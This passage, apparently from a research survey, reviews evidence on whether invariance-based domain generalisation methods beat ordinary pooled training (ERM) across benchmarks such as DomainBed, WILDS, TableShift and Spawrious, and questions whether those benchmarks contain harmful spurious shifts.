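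*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a more careful way to choose settings for ordinary pooled training. Each task had 64 combinations of learning rate, dropout and similar settings. After studying eight tasks in detail, Zaveri fixed a rule: keep the 16 combinations with the best pooled validation, then choose the one with the highest score, defined as average accuracy on left-out training environments minus the standard deviation of those accuracies. On 14 new test environments, the rule's choice was more accurate than pooled validation's choice five times and less accurate nine times, although it had the higher score on the left-out training environments every time. The average gain in test accuracy was 0.10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. The experiment varied only ordinary training settings, so it did not test whether such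 a rule could choose a good invariance penalty.

The accuracy lost by choosing poor settings depends on the problem. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the settings that were best on validation data were not the best on at least one outside dataset in five of six searches, but the average loss was within the noise. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a larger loss when networks had to recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. Validation on familiar combinations was usually the better selection rule there, but its accuracy still differed from oracle selection's by 9.26% on average. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) notes that accuracy on one distribution is sometimes uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with accuracy on another, so no rule based on validation accuracy can be reliable in general.

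### DomainBed, WILDS and TableShift

The first release of DomainBed compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Four were Coloured MNIST, PACS, VLCS and DomainNet. The other three were Rotated MNIST (digits rotated by different angles), Office-Home (everyday objects in several styles) and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different camera sites). The algorithms were ERM, IRM, Group DRO and six others, four of which are designed to give a network's features the same distribution in every environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test environment, repeated the whole study three times, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

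| Selection rule | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best alternative, average of seven datasets | IRM, average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 62.9% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 69.2% |

CORAL makes the means and covariances of the features similar across environments, and MMD does the same for their whole distributions. No alternative beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any selection rule. IRM's small lead under oracle selection came entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM averaged 70.7%. Some losses were much larger than the gains. On DomainNet with pooled validation, for example, Group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

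ERM also beat the best previously published results on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example with 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They attribute this to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They add that other methods might also benefit from these improvements, but when they gave every method the same improvements, none did clearly better than ERM.

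WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, uses real data such as satellite images, tissue samples and written reviews. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) report in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that neither IRM nor CORAL improved on ERM on any of the seven WILDS datasets. On Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, both were more than ten percentage points less accurate than ERM.

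Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, looked for the causes of such failures by dividing a network's test error into four parts. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of training cases and 20% of cases in new environments. Its error in the new environments would be 5% with the best final layer for those environments, and 8% with the best single final layer for old and new environments together. Of the 20 percentage points, 2 come from underfitting, 3 from features that cannot separate the classes in new environments, 3 from features that separate them differently in new environments than in old ones, and 12 from a poorly chosen final layer.

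The largest part varied with the method, the dataset and the strength of the penalty. On Coloured MNIST, most algorithms made the features look alike in the training environments but not in the test environment. On Camelyon17, stronger penalties made the features more alike everywhere but less useful for the unseen hospitals. Keeping the features fixed and improving only the classifier helped substantially, even with simple algorithms. This fits the earlier evidence that ERM's features are often better than its final layer.

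*Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (Gardner, 2024) presents TableShift, which compares 19 types of model on 15 tabular tasks. Standard models matched or beat the robust and invariance-based ones. Models that were more accurate in the training environments were usually more accurate in new ones too. Accuracy in the training environments and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in new environments.

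A related study in the same dissertation found that tree ensembles were much less sensitive to their settings than distributionally robust methods. An analyst who can try only a few settings is therefore more likely to end up with a poor robust model than a poor tree ensemble. The robust methods were also more sensitive to the criterion used to choose settings. Their worst-group accuracy dropped significantly when Gardner chose settings by the average loss over the hardest cases instead of by overall accuracy.

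### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

These three benchmarks are several years old, and newer methods have appeared since. *HAROOD*, by Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025), tests how well methods recognise activities such as walking using data from wearable sensors. It compares 16 methods, with two network designs and two selection rules, under shifts between people, sensor positions, datasets and times. No method was consistently best. Lu and colleagues suggest CORAL and two gradient-matching methods, Fish and Fishr, for people who don't know which to choose.

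The results are more favourable to the alternatives in Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, which covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Each method had its default settings and ten random alternatives, and pooled validation chose among them. In total the researchers trained 7,402 networks. The table gives average accuracy in new environments for ERM and two of the eight alternatives, with all available kinds of input:

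| Task | ERM | MOOSA | JAT | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 67.5% | 65.9% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 70.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

MOOSA, JAT and CMRF each had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten of Dong and colleagues' comparisons with several training environments, counting different combinations of inputs separately. The average gain was 3.5 points for MOOSA and 1.9 for JAT. Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal and stress that no method wins everywhere. That seems too harsh given these results, although the ten comparisons are not independent, since eight of them use the same two datasets.

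Stability across environments may not have produced these gains. MOOSA gives the network extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, which may just help it combine sound and video. JAT does try to remove information about the environment from the features, but its gains were smaller. A method can also do well on one task and badly on another. MBCD had the best average on several versions of the kitchen task but the lowest on motor faults, slightly below ERM.

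Researchers proposing new methods for images also still report gains. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that adding a step early in training to make the environments' gradients agree raised ERM's accuracy by an average of 2.4% on five benchmarks. The same step made IRM considerably worse. The reported gains are worth taking seriously, but the history of DomainBed is a reason to wait for a comparison by someone else.

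### The effect of large-scale pretraining

Many recent image methods start from large pretrained networks such as CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the recent progress comes from this pretraining. For each test image, they measured how closely the pretrained network's representation matched its representation of a caption naming the correct class. They split the test images of five DomainBed datasets into a well-matched group and a poorly matched group.

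| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Averaging weights during training | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all environments, including the target | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

ERM made the pretrained network worse, probably by overwriting general features with details of the training environments. CORAL, which aligns the environments, did not prevent this. CLIPood did much better by keeping the weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained network. The successful methods therefore seem to work mainly by preserving what the network learned in pretraining. On images poorly matched to the pretraining data, about which the network had learned less, even the best methods were almost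 20 points below a network trained on all environments.

Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's designers recommended, so the methods were not tuned alike. Other results suggest that ERM can do better. The ERM network of Teterwak and colleagues scored 85.2% on PACS, whereas in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* a pooled logistic regression on the frozen features of a small CLIP network scored 95.0%. With the large CLIP network mentioned earlier, the regression matched PromptStyler, a specialised method that the paper treats as the state of the art. The pretrained networks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, ERM appears to compete well unless it changes good pretrained features too much.

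### Causal inputs in sixteen tabular tasks

Comparisons of algorithms leave open whether stable inputs would help if someone could identify them. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this directly by using expert knowledge to choose the inputs. They collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from TableShift. For each task, they sorted the inputs into groups:

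- A causal input almost certainly influences the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- An arguably causal input may influence the outcome, but the evidence is uncertain or the influence may run both ways. This set also includes all the causal inputs.
- An anti-causal input is almost certainly an effect of the outcome.

In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are racial groups. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is arguably causal. It raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely.

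For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and robust methods. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them by validation in the training environments, training about 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, models with all inputs had the highest accuracy in both the training and the test environments, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs came next, and those with only the causal inputs did worst.

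The causal models were also no better at keeping their accuracy in a new environment. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all inputs than with only the causal ones. The only exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model's accuracy dropped less because it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Models with only the causal inputs nearly did the same in seven of the 16 tasks.

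In all five tasks that contained anti-causal inputs (effects of the outcome), adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the test environment. This happened even though the anti-causal inputs, on their own, predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments and did extremely badly in the test environment in two of the tasks.

IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods need at least two training environments with enough data, so Nastl and Hardt could run them on only eight tasks. None did better than a standard model using the arguably causal inputs, and their results were often indistinguishable from those of standard models using one of the causal selections. The settings were chosen by validation in the training environments, so strong penalties were unlikely to be selected. Automatic searches for causes did no better, and invariant causal prediction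 found causes in only one of the six tasks where it was applied.

One weakness of the study is that the strictly causal sets are small. The one for hospital mortality has five of 7,491 inputs, so a model limited to them lacks much of the information, even if it is stable. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test. Both kinds of set also exclude stable effects of the outcome, which the best stable rule would keep. Nastl and Hardt partly address this by trying 500 random subsets of inputs per task. Almost none significantly beat the full set, but 500 is a tiny sample of the possible subsets when there are dozens or thousands of inputs.

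The exception was a task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the test environment. But this skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the exception does not support causal selection.

The theory assumes that the data include every direct cause of the outcome and that these causes produce it in the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt do not conclude that the theory is wrong, but they think real tabular data seldom meet these assumptions. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching considerably in Tennessee but much less in California.

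Even when the assumptions hold, a causal rule can be too cautious for moderate shifts, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example showed. In a similar simulation, Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal inputs gave the best accuracy in the new environment only when the shift was strong.

They also suggest why using all inputs worked well. They argue that if environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This holds under covariate shift, but not under a conditional shift large enough to change the best prediction. Such shifts may have been rare in the tasks they studied. This doesn't settle whether the datasets contain the kind of shift that stable methods were designed for.

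### Planted correlations in hospital data

Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with seven alternatives, including IRM, Group DRO and CORAL, under shifts that were certainly harmful. Using eICU, they trained networks on data from three American regions to predict death in hospital, then tested them on a fourth region, the South. Their second dataset combines chest X-rays from four sources, and its test environment is a hospital outside the United States.

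Unmodified ERM had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a network trained only on Southern patients. There was no harmful shift to correct, and strengthening the invariance penalties reduced performance. On the X-rays, ERM did worse than a locally trained network, averaging 0.862 over eight diagnoses compared with 0.894. With pooled validation, none of the alternatives scored above 0.857.

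Zhang and colleagues then gave the mortality model an extra input, a copy of the outcome with some of its values flipped. In the test region, 90% of the values were wrong. In training, the average share of wrong values was 10%, 30% or 50%, with a difference of ten points between one region and the next. They also tried choosing the settings on a separate group of patients for whom half the values were wrong. This simulates having some data from an environment between the training regions and the target. The table gives the AUROC in the test region for ERM and for whichever alternative did best:

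| Average share of wrong values in training | ERM, pooled validation | Best alternative, pooled validation | ERM, separate environment | Best alternative, separate environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

When the planted input was almost always right in training, ERM did worse than guessing in the test region. The alternatives did better than ERM, but with pooled validation even the best of them did worse than guessing. A network that was never given the planted input scored about 0.87. When the planted input carried no information on average, ERM alone scored nearly as well.

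The selection rule mattered more than the choice of method. In the hardest case, choosing ERM's settings on the separate environment raised its AUROC by 0.37, while replacing ERM with the best alternative raised AUROC by 0.10 with pooled validation and by 0.06 with the separate environment. These last two figures somewhat overstate the gain from switching methods, because an analyst would not know in advance which of the seven alternatives would do best.

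Zhang and colleagues also selected patients so that death was much more common among men in the training data and among women in the test region. Here the alternatives did not consistently beat ERM, nor did they make predictions fairer without losing accuracy. Including each patient's gender as an input made the results worse for every method, because the networks could then use the misleading association directly.

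### Language models

There is less evidence about large language models. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a language model with seven billion parameters to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one. They had the stronger model write four versions of each problem, one each about mathematics, medicine, law and science, with the same logical structure. Their new method weakens the parts of each training update on which the four versions disagree. They tested it on problems outside the training distribution from several reasoning benchmarks.

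| Method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| All four versions, ordinary average of the updates | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| New method | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |

IRM gained two to four points over plain fine-tuning, and the new method gained 12 to 14. But about ten of the 14 points on ARB came from averaging the updates from the four versions, which is itself a form of ERM. So most of that gain came from more varied training data, and the special treatment of disagreements added about four points. Cheng and colleagues designed the new method and ran all the baselines themselves, so an independent test with equal tuning would be useful here too.

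Their experiments also showed that such tests can overstate accuracy. When they let different versions of the same problem appear in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose by about ten points, because the model had already been trained on problems with the same logical structure.

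## Do the usual benchmarks contain the shifts that stable methods are meant for?

ERM's good results on DomainBed, WILDS and TableShift could mean that stable methods fail to remove unstable features, or that the test data contain few shifts in which those features do harm. Without such shifts, even a method that worked perfectly would have no advantage over ERM. Much of the debate is about a pattern that appears across many models tested on the same data.

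### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of a wide range of models on data from the training distribution and on shifted data. The two accuracies had a strong positive correlation in variants of the photo collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in satellite images, in wildlife photographs and in a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose.

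Formally, a set of models has this property if some constant $a$ and a small $\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f))\big|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every model } f.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so differences near 100% count for more. If $a$ is positive, the models show accuracy on the line. If $a$ is negative, models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy under the shift.

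Many researchers take the pattern as evidence that spurious correlations matter little in practice. If they mattered, some models would gain in-distribution accuracy by relying on an unstable feature and lose accuracy under the shift, so the line would slope downwards or the points would no longer fall on a line. Where the line holds, ordinary validation is enough to choose a model.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues quote a large study that found no "trade-off between accuracy and robustness", but report such trade-offs on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. The census and traffic data in WhyShift also give reason for doubt, since the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance was weak there when conditional shift was strong.

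Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models, because the line only describes differences between the models being compared. Suppose three networks classify 80%, 85% and 90% of Coloured MNIST images correctly when the colour matches the label, and 20%, 25% and 30% when it does not. At the average training flip rate of 0.15, they score 71%, 76% and 81%. At the test rate of 0.9, they score 26%, 31% and 36%. These scores lie on a perfect line, even though all three networks fail badly at test because they rely on colour. A network that ignores colour and scores 70% everywhere would not fall on this line, since it would be the worst in training and by far the best at test. A line among models that all depend on the same unstable feature is therefore not evidence that the feature is harmless.

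### When a shift exposes an unstable feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that ERM does well on the popular benchmarks because using unstable features does not lower accuracy on the test data. They call such benchmarks misspecified. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on these features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition in words: the unstable relation must be reversed in the test data, or its signal must be much weaker relative to the noise.

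The two-hospital example shows why the line depends on this. Take models that give $X_2$ a weight between 0 and 0.8 and $X_1$ the rest. Their expected squared errors are:

| Weight on $X_2$ | Training hospitals | New hospital, $c=0.4$ | New hospital, $c=4$ | New hospital, $X_2=-Y+u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.64 |
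| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 4.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 5.96 |

At $c=0.4$, the models keep the same order as in training, so a benchmark with this test hospital would show accuracy on the line, and ERM would perform best. At $c=4$, the signal in $X_2$ is so weak that relying on it helps only up to a weight of 0.2 and then does increasing harm. Reversing the relation also reverses the order of the models.

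Whether a benchmark contains the relevant shift depends on its training environments as well as its test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes Coloured MNIST experiments in environments where colour has a correlation of +90%, +80% or −90% with the label. The baseline methods did badly in the −90% environment. Adding another environment with a positive correlation left a wide gap between the worst environment and the typical one. Adding one at −80% nearly closed the gap, because the training data then included a reversal of the correlation. A benchmark with such a reversal in its training data can therefore fail to test whether a method relies on colour.

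### Which benchmarks pass?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still display accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that the researchers also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a text dataset.

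Salaudeen and different co-authors later found the line in the full test sets of PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, Camelyon17, CivilComments and a collection of chest X-rays, so the standard versions of all six fail by this criterion. The result for Camelyon17 differs from that of Teney and colleagues, which again suggests that the choice of models matters. Coloured MNIST meets the criterion by design, since its usual test environment reverses the relation between colour and label.

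Few datasets pass, and the audit suggests building more from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI gives a medical example in which a harmful shift is easy to imagine. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones a diagnosis would help.

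*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which environments look different from one another, from correlation shift, in which the relation between a feature and the label changes. Stable methods are meant for correlation shift, but most earlier work used datasets dominated by diversity shift. Switching from photographs to sketches, as in PACS, is a hard test, but it need not reverse any relation that the network learned from the photographs.

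Another possibility is that these benchmarks contain harmful relations that are too subtle for current methods to remove. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have simple unstable signals that shift strongly, which suits methods that use groups or compare distributions. The shifts in DomainBed-style data are subtle and spread over many dimensions, which can weaken the conditions that make removal feasible. Even when the signal is simple, the gain over ERM can be small. In the paper's experiment on a version of Coloured MNIST with 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0%, IRM 72.0% and a greyscale network 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%.

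Calling these benchmarks "misspecified" also assumes that their lack of harmful shifts is a flaw, when such shifts may be uncommon in practice. A dataset without harmful changes in unstable features is the wrong test of whether a method can ignore those features. But several of these datasets contain real differences between hospitals or camera sites. If using every available correlation works well on them, that is some evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon when a model moves between such sites. The evidence is limited because the benchmarks are not a random sample of the places where people use models.

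Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend prioritising benchmarks without a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and not averaging results over datasets. The advice against averaging is sound even if one rejects the other recommendation, because IRM's lead on DomainBed under oracle selection came entirely from Coloured MNIST.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

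Averages within a dataset can hide differences too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups of test examples on which the line is reversed. Their method, OODSelect, starts by training many models on the same data and recording which test examples each model classifies correctly. It then searches for the $S$ examples that minimise the correlation

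$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}$ contains each model's accuracy on the selected examples. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, penalises totals that differ from $S$, and improves the weights by gradient descent. It needs no information about patients, backgrounds or other possible groupings.

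The researchers trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, from small older networks to modern transformers. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversed line.

| Test data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed line | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
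| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The correlation was 0.85 over all images, −0.99 over a selected 10,000 and −0.46 over a selected 55,000. This is the only dataset where a subset containing more than half of the test data has a negative correlation. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while many of those left out show centred bobcats in daylight, as in the training data.

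The line can be reversed on most of the images but not over all of them, because the remaining images can outweigh the selected ones. A better model that loses one percentage point on 77% of the images needs to gain only about 3.4 points on the rest to do better overall.

### Could the search itself create these subsets?

OODSelect searches for examples that better models get wrong, and with enough examples to search, it would find some by luck. To guard against this, the researchers selected examples using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and measured the correlation on the last 20%. A pattern due to luck should not carry over to new models. The reversal also held when the two sets of models came from different families of network, though its strength changed, and rank correlations gave similar results.

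These checks hold out models but not examples. They show that new models will tend to make the same errors on the selected images, but not why. Wrong labels may be one reason. Suppose a model in a two-class task recognises the true class in a share $t$ of cases. It then scores $1-t$ on mislabelled examples, so a model with $t=0.9$ scores 10% and a model with $t=0.7$ scores 30%. The more accurate model will score lower on these examples in any new set of models, even without a spurious correlation.

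Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out label errors and general difficulty by examining the examples that most models misclassified. They report a correlation near zero on these examples. It is 0.00 for up to 1,000 chest X-rays, but there is hardly any variation to correlate if almost no model gets an example right. For the 2,500 to 10,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation ranged from −0.30 to −0.44. Difficulty or label errors can therefore produce a negative correlation by themselves, though a far weaker one than the −0.95 to −0.99 in OODSelect's subsets of the same size.

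Another result suggests that label errors are not the whole explanation. Models trained on images and captions, but not specifically for these tasks, showed strong positive correlations on the selected examples, including 0.94 for the chest X-rays. If most of the labels were wrong, better models of this kind should have done worse too. The researchers warn against concluding that these models are robust, since both sets of images may be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

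The subset sizes in the table can also overstate how many examples cause the reversal. Examples that every model gets right add the same amount to every model's score, so the search can include them without changing the direction of the correlation. Suppose a test set has 100 images on which better models do worse, 700 that all models classify correctly and 200 on which better models do better. The first two groups form a subset of 800 images on which better models score worse, although only 100 of those images cause the reversal. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients for whom better models do worse.

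A useful baseline would be to run the same search on fresh data from the training environments, because a shift could not explain any subset found there.

If unstable features explain the subsets, the examples in each subset should have something in common. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would. For the chest X-rays, images without an abnormality made up 39% of a selected subset and 38% of the full test set, so the reversal does not come from a different mix of the two classes. Other pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs) were more common in the subset, at 68% compared with 61%, but this modest difference does not identify the feature that misled the models. Automatic descriptions of the other image datasets, such as "extreme weather conditions", were too inconsistent to show whether those subsets shared a feature.

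In the preprint, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe the positive correlation as "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. In the abstract of the published version, they say that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. They also discuss the objection that a correlation that holds on the whole test set is not spurious. They reply that a historical bias may be present in both training and test data, so a model that relies on it looks accurate on average while failing the people whom the bias does not fit.

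### Benchmarks that disagree

Even benchmarks designed to contain spurious correlations often rank the same methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of images of objects in varied surroundings, were negatively correlated. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

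Bell and colleagues propose three tests of a benchmark:

- ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should agree most with others in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train the same network by ERM and with extra weight for small groups, and compare how well the two explain the labels of the worst test group:

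$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs, ERM model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. In the table, "spread" is a standard deviation in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so a value near zero is a bad result.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM over groups | Spread of methods | Agreement score |
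|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks rely on the backgrounds of photographs, failed all three tests. ERM was about equally accurate on every group, so other methods had little to improve. MultiNLI failed only the test of agreement. That result is less certain, because $K$ is not comparable between image and language networks, as Bell and colleagues note, and most of the benchmarks compared contain images.

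For a new dataset, they recommend calculating its $K$ and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This requires group labels. They tested the advice on eight datasets against the usual practice of using the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Following the advice led to a better method in six cases, but the average gain in worst-group accuracy was only about 0.3 percentage points, and on MetaShift accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Group DRO and simple methods that balance the groups were among the most consistent across the benchmarks.

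Results on two benchmarks may also agree because some models are better overall. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes a way to correct for this on language tasks. The method predicts each model's accuracy on two shifted test sets from its in-distribution accuracy, then correlates the prediction errors for the two sets. A positive correlation means that models that do better than predicted under one shift tend to do so under the other.

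### A benchmark built to make ERM fail

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) created *Spawrious*, a set of about 152,000 computer-generated photographs of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the one-to-one tasks, each breed appears on its own typical background in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest show a background common to all breeds. In the test data, every breed appears on a background it never had in training, and in all but one case that background was typical of another breed. All methods were 98% to 99% accurate on fresh training-type images, so ordinary validation did not reveal whether they relied on the background.

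The table shows average accuracy over six test tasks for two sizes of network:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| CausIRL | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |

With the larger network, ERM came last, 7.3 points behind CORAL but only 0.04 points behind MMD-AAE. With the smaller network, MMD-AAE was the best method and IRM came last. CORAL and the similar method CausIRL beat ERM by about seven points with both networks. CORAL was about level with ERM on DomainBed, so its gain here is good evidence that such a method can help when backgrounds do change places.

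The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives to ERM. Lynch and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights for ERM, then ran ten further trials for each of the other methods to tune its own settings. They also used ERM's performance to label combinations of breed and background as easy, medium or hard. We therefore cannot use *Spawrious* to estimate how often ERM would fail elsewhere. The same is true of any collection of benchmarks chosen by Bell and colleagues' first test, because that test excludes datasets on which ERM performs equally well on all groups.

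Most methods did worse on the many-to-many tasks, especially the medium and hard versions. In the easy version, bulldogs appear only on dirt in one training environment and only in the jungle in the other, while dachshunds do the opposite. Labradors and corgis alternate between snow and beach in the same way. At test time, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on snow and beach, and labradors and corgis appear on dirt and in the jungle. Comparing the training environments can show that dirt does not identify a bulldog, but not that dirt and jungle are unreliable signs of "bulldog or dachshund", because that relation is perfect in both environments.
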